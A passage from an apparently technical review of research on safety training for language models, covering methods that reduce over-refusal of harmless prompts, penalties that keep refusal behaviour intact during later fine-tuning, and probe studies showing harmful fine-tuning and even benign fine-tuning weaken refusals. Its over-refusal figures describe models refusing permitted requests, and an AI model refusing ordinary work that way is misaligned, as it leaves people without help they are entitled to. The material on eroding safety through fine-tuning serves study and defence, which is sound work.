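A weight of 50 is also very large. At that weight, raising the share of variance in the top axes from 50% to 60% would lower the total loss by 5, while the cross-entropy of a model that writes well is typically around 1. The Ref-Teacher's penalty adds only about 0.17 at its default weight. VCL would overwhelm the task loss unless the share had little room to change, which is plausible if a few axes already hold most of the variance. The sensitivity tests fit this explanation, since helpfulness suffered when $\gamma$ was too large and $k$ was small,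 and a small $k$ leaves more variance outside the top axes for the loss to move.

In the results below, compliance is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, and the HarmBench column measures safe behaviour on harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | XSTest compliance | OKTest compliance | OR-Bench compliance | HarmBench safety | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
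| Llama-3.2-1B | Plain | 51 | 53 | 76 | 74 | 42 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | With VCL | 86 | 76 | 87 | 84 | 42 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 56 | 58 | 80 | 78 | 66 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With VCL | 89 | 79 | 90 | 86 | 65 | 58 |

Over-refusal on XSTest fell by 35 points on the smaller model and 33 on the larger one. Safety also improved, and MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed within a point of the originals. The model trained with VCL also answered the exam question with study advice. RepBend's loss made some models refuse nearly everything, so a loss term on activations can evidently cause or reduce over-refusal, depending on its design. The tables don't show how much the results vary between training runs. Without the variance shares, the improvement also can't confirm the explanation that motivated VCL.

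### Where borderline prompts become hard to tell apart

To find the cause of over-refusal, Chen and colleagues studied the prompts that produce it. They trained a linear probe at various layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell 200 harmful prompts from 200 harmless ones that look harmful. They also computed a separation ratio, which is the squared distance between the two groups' means divided by the average squared distance of prompts from their own group's mean.

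| Layer | Probe AUROC | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.684 | 0.087 |
| 9 | 0.761 | 0.219 |
| 13 | 0.858 | 0.357 |
| 17 | 0.737 | 0.311 |
| 21 | 0.716 | 0.288 |
| 25 | 0.686 | 0.259 |
| 29 | 0.678 | 0.207 |

The groups are easiest to tell apart at layer 13. Even there, the distance between their means is only about 0.6 times the distance from a typical prompt to its own group's mean, so the groups overlap heavily.

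These results are much weaker than those for obvious cases, such as the 99.2% accuracy of a single direction in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. A developer who tests a separation method on school mathematics and film reviews will learn little about how it treats a question about killing a computer process.

The decline after layer 13 could mean that the model loses a distinction it made earlier and therefore refuses too many harmless prompts. But late layers also prepare the reply, and Llama-2-7B-Chat answers only 26% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set chosen to provoke refusals. If the model is about to refuse both harmful and harmless prompts, their late activations should look alike. The overlap may be an effect of the decision to refuse rather than its cause, and the probe can't distinguish the two.

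In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found another reason why a single direction handles borderline prompts poorly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct legitimate tasks that involved alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. When the model wrongly refused a task, its activations stayed close to those for tasks of the same kind that it answered. The direction from answered to wrongly refused prompts differed between tasks, and its average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the usual refusal direction at layer 17. Removing the usual direction therefore reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones.

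A probe in the same study separated harmful prompts from wrongly refused ones almost perfectly as early as the first layer. Maskey and colleagues warn that it may have learned differences in wording between the datasets. Chen and colleagues' probe reached only 0.612 at layer 1, so wording probably explains less of its success at layer 13.

### Removing the push that refusals share

Over-refusal can also arise because training on harmful prompts changes weights that borderline prompts use too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked refusal probabilities while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B and found over-refusal early in training. It attributes this to refusal spreading to prompts that the model processes similarly to harmful ones.

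Chen and colleagues describe this spillover in terms of gradients. Suppose a model has two weights and, for a borderline prompt, the gradient that would make a refusal more likely is (2, 1), while the gradient for the correct, helpful reply is (1, 2). The harmful examples together push the weights by (3, 0). The change in each reply's log-probability is the dot product of its gradient with this update, multiplied by the learning rate. The table omits the learning rate.

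| Update | Refusal | Helpful reply | Preference for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From harmful examples: (3, 0) | +6 | +3 | +3 |
| From the helpful reply: (1, 2) | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| From the helpful reply, projected: (0, 2) | +2 | +4 | −2 |

Training on the harmful examples makes both replies more likely, especially the refusal. Training on the helpful reply counters this preference only weakly, because part of its update lies along the same first axis. With that part removed, the probability of the helpful reply rises slightly less and that of the refusal rises much less, so the preference for refusal falls twice as much.

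GOAL uses this projection to edit the updates from borderline prompts. It first computes gradients for 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals and takes their top ten directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. It then replaces each borderline example's gradient $g$ with $g - VV^{\top}g$ and leaves the gradients from harmful and ordinary prompts unchanged. Across three models, 70% to 76% of borderline test prompts met the condition under which, to a first approximation, this edit helps.

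The team compared the projection with several alternatives on Llama-2-7B-Chat, all without GOAL's separation loss. Compliance is averaged over five sets of borderline prompts, and safety is the share of safe replies on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

| Change to plain fine-tuning | Compliance (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 96 |
| Remove ten directions taken from harmful prompts | 87.4 | 95 |
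| Remove only the average harmful gradient | 86.2 | 95 |
| Remove ten directions taken from ordinary prompts | 73.1 | – |
| Remove ten random directions | 81.1 | – |
| Halve the weight of harmful examples | 87.5 | 86 |

Halving the weight of harmful examples raised compliance as much as the projection did, but it also lowered safety by ten points. This is good evidence for editing the borderline examples' gradients instead of down-weighting the harmful examples.

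The random control, which removes ten random directions from the gradient, is harder to interpret. The adapters have more than a million trainable parameters, so these directions should contain less than a thousandth of a percent of the gradient's squared length. Removing them should change almost nothing, yet compliance fell by more than four points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because plain fine-tuning varied by less than one point between random seeds on each benchmark. Until someone explains this drop, the projection's two-point gain is uncertain.

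The evidence is stronger for the complete method, which combines projection and separation loss. The method averaged about 91% compliance on Llama-2-7B-Chat over five seeds, versus 86% for plain fine-tuning. Human judges, who didn't know which model had written each reply, rated 76% of its replies to 200 borderline prompts as both compliant and useful, compared with 66.5% for plain fine-tuning. So the extra compliance didn't come from garbled or empty answers. Chen and colleagues show plots in which the two groups look further apart after training, but they don't report the probe's AUROC for the trained model, so it's unknown how much of the lost distinction GOAL restores in late layers.

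The choice of layers mattered more than either component. Training layers 14 to 24 instead of 12 to 22 lowered compliance from 90.9% to 80.9%. Layers 12 to 22 include layer 13, where the probe worked best, but training layer 13 alone gave only 73.6% compliance.

The training data accounted for most of GOAL's gain. Before this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 61.9% of the borderline prompts. Plain fine-tuning on 500 examples, 100 of them borderline prompts with helpful replies, raised this to 85.5%, about four-fifths of GOAL's total gain. The model also improved on OKTest and CoCoNot, although none of the training prompts came from them. The newer Qwen3-8B already answered 92.7% before training. GOAL raised this only to 95.3%, and the model's MMLU score fell from 76.8% to 76.0%.

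## Penalties that hold activations in place during later fine-tuning

Once a model separates harmful from harmless requests, a developer may want to keep that separation while fine-tuning the model on a new task. Methods for this use a retain term, which penalizes changes to the model's activations, without a separation penalty. If the retain term is too strong, it may stop the model from learning the new task.

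### LDIFS: holding the whole activation

The simplest of these penalties is LDIFS, short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space", which penalises the distance between the old and new activations at several layers. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Fine-tuning CLIP on one kind of image had made it worse at recognising others. In tests on ten image datasets, Mukhoti and colleagues report that LDIFS preserved more of the old knowledge than L2SP, an older method that penalises the squared distance between the old and new weights, and did not lower accuracy on the new task.

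LDIFS worked much worse on language models. In the main comparison by Ham and colleagues, it kept the average harmful score down to 6.7, but accuracy on school mathematics was only 16.4%, compared with 39.3% for plain fine-tuning. Accuracy was still only 18.0% when the customer's data were entirely clean, so harmful data didn't cause this loss. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 2,500 examples raised accuracy from 39.9% to 46.4% with plain fine-tuning, but only from 16.7% to 17.6% with LDIFS.

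The contrast with CLIP likely arises because image classifiers usually get a new output layer for each task. That layer can learn the task while the activations below it barely change. In LoRA fine-tuning of a language model, the matrix that turns the last activation into token probabilities usually stays frozen. The model can then change its answers only by changing its activations, which LDIFS penalises.

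The cost varied with the task and the model. In these tests, 10% of the customer's data were harmful.

| Model and task | Harmful score, plain | Harmful score, LDIFS | Accuracy, plain (%) | Accuracy, LDIFS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, mathematics | 19.5 | 4.1 | 41.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama3-8B, film reviews | 41.7 | 10.6 | 93.3 | 87.8 |
| Llama3-8B, news topics | 26.8 | 9.2 | 82.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama3-8B, AlpacaEval | 23.7 | 5.7 | 32.7 | 33.7 |
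| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 26.1 | 2.9 | 56.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, mathematics | 11.3 | 9.3 | 60.0 | 63.9 |

On Qwen, LDIFS didn't reduce accuracy but barely improved safety, so the penalty may have constrained that model less. On AlpacaEval, it gave a much lower harmful score with no loss of accuracy, probably because general instructions required little change from a model that had already trained on similar data. Ham and colleagues report LDIFS at only one strength, and a weaker penalty might have given a better balance on mathematics. In the main comparison, the Ref-Teacher's student was safer and far more accurate, so this level of safety doesn't require losing so much accuracy.

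### The Safety-Direction Penalty: holding one direction

A narrower penalty might keep the model safe and leave it free to learn. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, penalise movement along one direction per layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^{\,2}, \qquad d_\ell = (h'_\ell - h_\ell)\cdot\hat{s}_\ell.$$

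Here $h_\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ are the old and new activations at layer $\ell$, $M$ is the set of penalised layers and $\hat{s}_\ell$ is the safety direction. To find this direction, the researchers paired each of 520 harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and with a compliant reply, then took the difference between the mean activations at the end of the two kinds of reply. Both kinds of reply follow the same prompts, so the direction reflects the difference between refusing and complying and can't reflect differences between harmful and harmless prompts.

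Suppose the safety direction is (0.8, 0.6), as in the earlier toy example. If training moves an activation by (−3, 4), the squared distance is 25 but the movement along the safety direction is zero, so this penalty is zero. A move of (4, 3) has the same length but lies entirely along the safety direction, so the penalty is 25.

The method addresses a side effect of training on reasoning. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 mathematics, coding and general problems with long worked solutions. The data contained nothing harmful, yet harmful scores about doubled. But Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and Qwen2.5 14B did not become more harmful after similar training, so the team tested the penalty only on the 3B and 7B Qwen models. In the table, SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions and AIME is a mathematics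 competition. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Harmful score | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Plain | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | With penalty | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
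| Qwen2.5 7B | With penalty | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

Both safety measures returned to about their original levels. Plain fine-tuning had barely improved reasoning, so these tests can't show whether a model trained with the penalty could still learn a demanding new skill. GPQA scores with the penalty were below those of both the original and the plainly fine-tuned models, though each score comes from a single run.

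The 3B model's harmful score also doesn't reflect a serious fault. Of its 300 replies to harmful prompts, 181 got stuck in repetitive loops, which the researchers counted as refusals. Only 89 were short refusals or refusals after reasoning. In 56 of the loops, the model wrote some harmful content before the reply was cut off. Counting those 56 as harmful would raise the score from 10.0 to 28.7, above the 20.3 for plain fine-tuning, although the plain fine-tuning score might also rise under the same rule.

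Zhu and colleagues don't report the number of loops for the model fine-tuned without the penalty, so the reasoning data may have caused some of them. But loops became more common as the penalty covered more layers, rising from 33 with two layers to 81 with seven and 181 with fourteen. This is some of the clearest evidence that a penalty meant to preserve a representation can damage a model's writing. They also don't report how often the model looped on harmless requests.

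### How the penalty's strength and layers affect it

The team varied the penalty weight on the 3B model over a 500-fold range. The AIME column averages both years.

| λ | Harmful score | SafetyBench (%) | GPQA (%) | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 64.9 | 27.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 67.4 | 26.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 18.0 | 67.7 | 23.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.2 |
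| 1.0 | 9.3 | 66.5 | 23.7 | 2.3 |
| 5.0 | 13.3 | 66.6 | 27.7 | 3.2 |

The harmful score rises from 10.3 to 18.0 and falls back to 10.0 between neighbouring weights. Repeated judging of the same replies changed the score by at most 1.3 points, so the jump probably reflects differences between training runs. It also makes the penalty's overall benefit less certain, because the whole drop from plain fine-tuning was about 10 points. The AIME scores are more consistent, staying above 5% at the two smallest weights and falling to about 2–3% at all the larger ones. This suggests that a heavier penalty weakened reasoning somewhat. Zhu and colleagues chose 0.5 as the best balance, but 0.01 gave a lower harmful score and better results on both reasoning tests.

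The choice of layers mattered at least as much. The team first penalised the layers where plain fine-tuning had changed activations on harmful prompts the most relative to those on harmless prompts. On the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough. On the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 almost eliminated movement along the safety direction in those layers but left it as large as before in later ones, and the harmful score fell only to 18.7. When the penalty covered just layers 20 and 21, movement in the next five layers was 2.8 times as large as with plain fine-tuning. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought the harmful score down to 10.0.

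Penalizing more layers didn't always help. Adding layers 20 to 23 to the penalty on the 7B model raised its harmful score from 11.3 to 19.3. The researchers attribute this to larger movement in layer 24, the first layer without a penalty. But the last three layers moved less than half as far as they had under the narrower penalty, so the total movement along the safety direction doesn't explain the result. The researchers chose which layers to penalize using the same 300 prompts that produced the reported harmful scores, which probably makes the method look better than it would on new prompts.

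Another weakness in the case for the safety direction is that one result depends on how the researchers calculated the change in harmfulness. Across prompts, displacement along the direction correlated with this change at 0.48 on the 3B model and 0.28 on the 7B model. Negative displacement means movement towards compliance, so a positive correlation supports the researchers' account only if they subtracted the new harmfulness score from the old one. If they subtracted the old score from the new one, movement towards refusal was associated with increased harmfulness.

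The penalty is computed only on reasoning problems, but it also reduced the movement of activations on harmful prompts almost to zero in the penalised layers. Zhu and colleagues argue that the effect must carry over because the adapter makes the same weight change for every input, but the same change can affect some activations and not others. For example, if training changes a row of weights from (2, 0) to (2, 5), the output for the activation (1, 0) stays at 2, while the output for (0, 1) goes from 0 to 5.

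### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints*, argue that a penalty on activations alone leaves exactly this gap, and that a constraint on weights alone leaves another. For a layer that computes $y = f(Wh)$, they approximate the change in its output as

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\big(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0\big),$$

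where $W_0$ and $h_0$ are the original weights and input, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Holding the weights still removes the second term but not the first, so a shift in the incoming activation still changes the output. Holding activations still on a set of reference prompts removes the first term, but the weights can change in ways that matter only for other prompts.

The argument about activations is sound, as the row of weights above shows, but the argument about weights holds only for a single layer, not for a whole network. On a given prompt, a layer's input can change only if training has changed the weights before it, so a constraint that held every weight still would also hold every activation still. Activations can change despite the constraint when a method constrains only some of the weights, as most methods do, including this one.

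Their method, CWAC, has two parts. The first restricts updates to the matrix that writes each constrained layer's MLP output to the residual stream. Peng and colleagues collect the inputs to this matrix on harmful prompts that the original model refuses, find the directions in which those inputs have almost no component, and project weight updates onto those directions. If all the harmful inputs lay along (1, 0), the projection would turn an update of (3, 5) into (0, 5), and the matrix's outputs for those inputs would not change. In practice, the outputs may be less well protected. The published algorithm projects the gradient, but the AdamW optimiser then rescales each weight's update separately, which can move the update out of the permitted directions.

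The second part is a penalty on changes in activations. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a small number of active features, identifies 100 features tied to refusal. The penalty is the squared change in those features on harmful prompts, weighted by λ = 0.5. Unlike LDIFS, it does not penalize changes in the rest of the activation.

An ablation on four chat models tested each part alone. The harmful scores below are averages over three harmless fine-tuning tasks (film reviews, news topics and mathematics), and the accuracy figures are for mathematics.

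| Model | Harmful score, plain | Weights only | Activations only | Both | Accuracy (%), plain | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 | 68.5 | 61.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 | 71.1 | 62.3 | 61.1 | 72.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 75.1 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 77.1 |

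Each constraint alone cut the harmful score by at least half, so neither was easy to get around in practice. On Mistral, the weight constraint alone did better than both together on all three tasks. On Llama-2, combining them helped by less than 2 points. The paper reports an average of 17.8 for the weight constraint on Llama-2, but the three task scores it lists average 14.5.

Either constraint alone usually lowered mathematics accuracy by 6 to 10 points, but applying both did not lower it. This is puzzling because a second constraint further limits what training can do, so it shouldn't normally restore accuracy lost to the first. Variation between runs may be part of the explanation, since the full method on Llama-3-8B scored 78.1% on mathematics in the main results and 72.3% in the ablation.

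Peng and colleagues also tested different learning rates, which affect how firmly a fixed penalty holds a model in place. As they raised the rate, CWAC's harmful score rose from 35 to 68, and plain fine-tuning's rose from 53 to 80. The constraints reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it. AlpacaEval scores stayed within about 2 points of plain fine-tuning on all four models, so the method doesn't seem to harm general replies. The evaluation didn't include over-refusal.

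### Adapting λ during training

A fixed λ may be too weak when the new task pulls hard against safety and needlessly strong when it doesn't. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, adjust it automatically while fine-tuning guard models, classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. Their penalty is the squared movement of activations along 32 directions that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, with more weight on directions where activations are larger. Every 20 steps, the training program computes $s$, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the task loss and the penalty, and updates λ:

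$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}s\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow 0.95\,\lambda + 0.05\,\lambda_{\text{new}}.$$

The proposed value is 1.5 times the current one if the gradients point in opposite directions ($s = -1$), and half the current one if they point in the same direction ($s = 1$). The program keeps the proposed value between 0.0001 and 1.

The smoothing in the second formula lets λ change very little. Even in total conflict, one update multiplies λ by only 1.025. Three passes over 2,000 examples, with 32 examples per weight update, take about 190 steps, which allows about nine updates of λ. Starting from 0.1, λ could rise to at most 0.125 or fall to about 0.08. If the program counts each smaller batch of eight examples as a step, λ could still only range from about 0.04 to 0.25. The method is therefore close to a fixed penalty, and the published results include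 no run with a fixed λ for comparison.

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on harmless instructions from Alpaca. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% without the penalty and to 75% with it. WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5% without it and to 20% with it. These rates come from searching for refusal phrases in replies to only 20 prompts. Searching for refusal phrases suits guard models badly because they are designed to label requests. By this measure, the original LlamaGuard refused 5% of harmful prompts, and 90% of its outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance.

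Granite Guardian's failure also looks more like a general breakdown than a specific loss of safety. After plain fine-tuning, all its outputs were incoherent, and its activations on harmful and harmless prompts were practically identical. The penalty evidently prevented this. However, the paper doesn't report accuracy on the task the models were learning, so the results can't show how much, if at all, the penalty hindered that learning.

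### Do safety and useful skills share directions?

A narrow penalty can leave performance on the new task largely intact only if the directions it protects matter little for that task. Zhu and colleagues tested this by computing a reasoning direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on correct and incorrect solutions. They compared it with the safety direction after rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction. The cosine similarity was negative in most layers, so better reasoning tended to go with movement away from refusal, but its average magnitude was only about 0.13. In the last three layers of the 7B model, it reached about −0.7, so a penalty there would directly oppose much of what reasoning training does. The team applied the penalty in layers 15 to 19, where the similarity was between −0.07 and −0.21.

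Ponkshe and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that the largest directions in the weight change from safety training affect useful and harmful learning alike (see the section on HARC). Two further tests support their conclusion. In the first, those directions captured about as much of a useful or harmful update as the same number of random directions would. The second compared the main directions of updates from safety, useful and harmful training. If safety had its own subspace, safety and harmful updates should overlap most, since they change the same behaviour in opposite ways. But that pair never had the highest overlap, and sometimes had the lowest.

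These tests rule out one kind of safety subspace, made up of the largest directions in a weight change. Such directions might affect every skill because they are large. Some of the effects were also small. On Llama-3.2 1B, a harmful update restricted to the top three-quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.55 for random directions. CWAC chooses directions differently, based on the inputs that harmful prompts produce, and its weight constraint did preserve much of the models' safety. Used alone, the constraint lowered mathematics scores by 6 to 9 points, as one would expect if safety and mathematics share directions.

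A pruning study from April 2026 reached the opposite conclusion, that harmful generation is separable in aligned models. The methods differ enough that both findings could be right. Pruning sets individual weights to zero, while Ponkshe and colleagues add or remove whole directions, each of which combines many weights. A few scattered weights could be essential for harmful text without lining up with any of the largest directions. The studies also test different things. The ability to write harmful text may depend on its own weights even if the decision to refuse depends on weights that other skills use. A penalty that preserves refusal would then still conflict with the new task. Removing the weights for harmful text might avoid that conflict, as long as later fine-tuning didn't rebuild the ability in other weights.

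## Does separation make a model refuse? Evidence from fine-tuned models

Separation methods assume that a model will refuse harmful requests more reliably if its activations distinguish them more clearly from harmless ones. Models that became more compliant during fine-tuning provide a test of this assumption. Restoring the separation might restore refusals if these models comply because their activations no longer distinguish harmful requests, but more separation may not help if the activations still do.

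### A probe that stays fixed

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, published in November 2026, ran this test on 138 fine-tuned models. The researchers took eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and fine-tuned each with LoRA on five harmless datasets: two of general instructions and one each of coding, mathematics and medical exam questions. Three random seeds per combination gave 120 models. The other 18 came from full fine-tuning of two of the chat models on the instruction and coding data.

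Before fine-tuning, the team trained a linear probe at each layer to tell 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones. They then tested the same probes, without retraining, on the fine-tuned models' activations for 288 new requests of each kind. Keeping the probes fixed tests whether the information that distinguishes the requests is still in the same form, whereas retraining them on each fine-tuned model would show only whether it is still somewhere in the activations.

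One set of probes used the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness direction. Another used the last token of the chat template, where they found the refusal direction and where the model computes the first word of its reply.

AUROC was close to 1 at both tokens, so the researchers needed a measure that could still register a change. For each probe they computed

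$$d' = \frac{\text{mean harmful score} - \text{mean harmless score}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}.$$

A retention of 1 means the probe separates the two groups as well as before. Each model's figure is the median over most layers in the second half of the network.

### Intact at the request, weaker at the reply

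The team counted a model's refusals as weakened if it complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. By this standard, refusals had weakened in 84 of the 138 models. The table gives median retention for the two groups.

| What the probe reads | End of request, refusals kept | End of request, refusals weakened | End of template, refusals kept | End of template, refusals weakened |
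|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, fixed probe | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Harmfulness, retrained probe | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Harmfulness, requests from other sources | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At the end of the request, the fixed probe had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every model. One version of Ministral-8B, fine-tuned on coding examples, complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3%. In that version, the probe's AUROC at the end of the request was still 0.9992. Retention was 1.03 at the end of the request and 0.45 at the end of the template.

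Even with a retention of 0.38, the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly at that token, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. For example, if harmless requests score 0 on average in the original model and harmful ones 8, with a standard deviation of 1, then $d'$ is 8. In the models with weakened refusals, the median gap shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.3. Applied to the example, these changes give a harmful mean of 4.24 and a $d'$ of 3.3. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is still 0.99, but a threshold halfway between the original means, at 4, now misses 43% of harmful requests. The median miss rate in the study was 39%, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

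The shift was also closely related to the models' behaviour. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87 at the end of the template and 0.16 at the end of the request. Within a single model, the harmful requests it complied with had moved furthest towards the harmless side. The requests' scores in the original model barely predicted which ones the fine-tuned model would comply with, so these were not simply borderline requests.

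Separation doesn't always predict refusal. In one fine-tuned Llama model, a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30 on a scale where the original harmless mean is 0 and the harmful mean is 1, but the model still refused it. The fraction of separation a model keeps also can't be used to rank different models by safety. Versions of Qwen3-32B that kept 0.57 to 0.76 of the separation became 11 to 20 points more compliant, while some versions of Gemma that kept only 0.42 to 0.50 became at most 8 points more compliant.

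Some of the loss of separation at the end of the template is unrelated to harm. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce new first words at this token, which changes the activations there, and a probe for the length of the request also lost separation. In models with weakened refusals, though, the length probe lost far less than the harmfulness probe. The retrained probe recovered part of the lost harmfulness separation, so some of the information was still present in a different form.

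### When the ranking survives but the threshold does not

The 138 models were trained on harmless data. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead trained six chat models on small sets of harmful requests with compliant replies. Afterwards, the models refused almost nothing. This study also used a fixed probe, applied at the last token of the prompt and at four depths in each network.

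After training on 100 harmful examples, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 over 72 combinations of model, layer and seed. But at the original threshold, its accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts was at most 60% in 49 of the 72 cases, where guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't measure this failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. If training lowers every score by 10, the order stays the same, but a fixed threshold may classify every prompt as harmless.

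Anyone who uses such a probe as a detector can correct part of this shift by choosing a new threshold from harmless prompts alone. In a test on new prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average accuracy from 60% to 71%. It doesn't change the model's refusals, because the threshold is part of the detector, and the model has no explicit threshold that a developer could reset. The model's later layers turn the activation into a reply, and they may respond quite differently to a shifted activation, even if a probe could still classify it.

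Lee and colleagues also trained probes on three base models and on the chat models built from them. They gave both models in each pair the same input tokens.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts alone | 0.834–0.846 |
| Probe on base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| Probe on the corresponding chat models | 0.946–0.976 |

Safety training added only 0.03 to 0.04 to a separation that already existed. Base models have learned from ordinary text which topics people treat as dangerous, but nobody has trained them to refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in 18 pairs of base and chat models, that chat training did not systematically make harmfulness easier to read from the updates that attention and the MLPs add to the residual stream. It did strengthen the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs. The team measured this contribution by converting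 the residual stream to word scores before and after each MLP, then calculating how much more the MLP raised refusal words over compliant ones for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The final quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the positive contributions in base models and 64% in chat models.

### How much simple word cues explain

Word counts could separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.84, so much of the apparent recognition of harm could be recognition of vocabulary. This was a difficult comparison, because Lee and colleagues took both kinds of prompts from the same dataset. When the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, words alone gave an AUROC of 0.992.

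The study of 138 models used a similar mixture, with harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, which makes its AUROC of 0.9987 less impressive. On requests from sources absent from the probe's training data, the AUROC in the original models was 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests, and 0.67 to 0.93 against harmless requests written to look harmful. Retention at the end of the request was also lower on unfamiliar sources, at 0.84 in the models with weakened refusals, so there may be some real loss there that the main test was too easy to reveal. But vocabulary can't explain the contrast between the two tokens, because the requests were the same at both.

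Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what such probes learn. Their probes, which used the last layer of several chat models, were over 98% accurate on familiar data. A simple classifier based on short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%. They then rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. Rewording the harmless versions brought accuracy back to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on the phrasing typical of harmful datasets.

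The same probes often failed on harmful prompts from other datasets, in one case labelling every HarmBench prompt harmless. But Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a shifted threshold would produce an accuracy of zero. The probes might still have scored those prompts as more harmful than most harmless ones. Their rewriting test is better evidence because it changed only the harmful content.

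These results matter for training as well as detection, because a separation penalty could enlarge the same differences in phrasing.

### The study that found less separation

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, with or without harmful examples, and report that separation fell in most layers as the model became more harmful. The harmful score was 3.07 after fine-tuning on clean data and 40.38 with 5% harmful data, where separation also fell more.

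Their separation ratio is like Chen and colleagues' ratio, but it uses plain distances instead of squared ones and activations averaged over all tokens in a prompt.

The denominator includes spread in every direction, including directions unrelated to harm. Suppose the harmful activations are (5, 1) and (5, −1) and the harmless ones are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The means are 5 apart and each activation is 1 from its mean, so the ratio is 5. If fine-tuning changes the second coordinates to 4 and −4 in both groups, the ratio falls to 1.25, but a probe that reads the first coordinate separates the groups as well as before.

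Fine-tuning does move activations in this way. In the study of 138 models, those with weakened refusals had activations at the end of the request that moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the original harmful and harmless means. The fixed probe's separation hardly changed. The different measures could therefore explain much of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues also show two-dimensional plots in which the clusters overlap after fine-tuning, but such plots keep only the directions with the most variance, and harmfulness may not lie along those directions.

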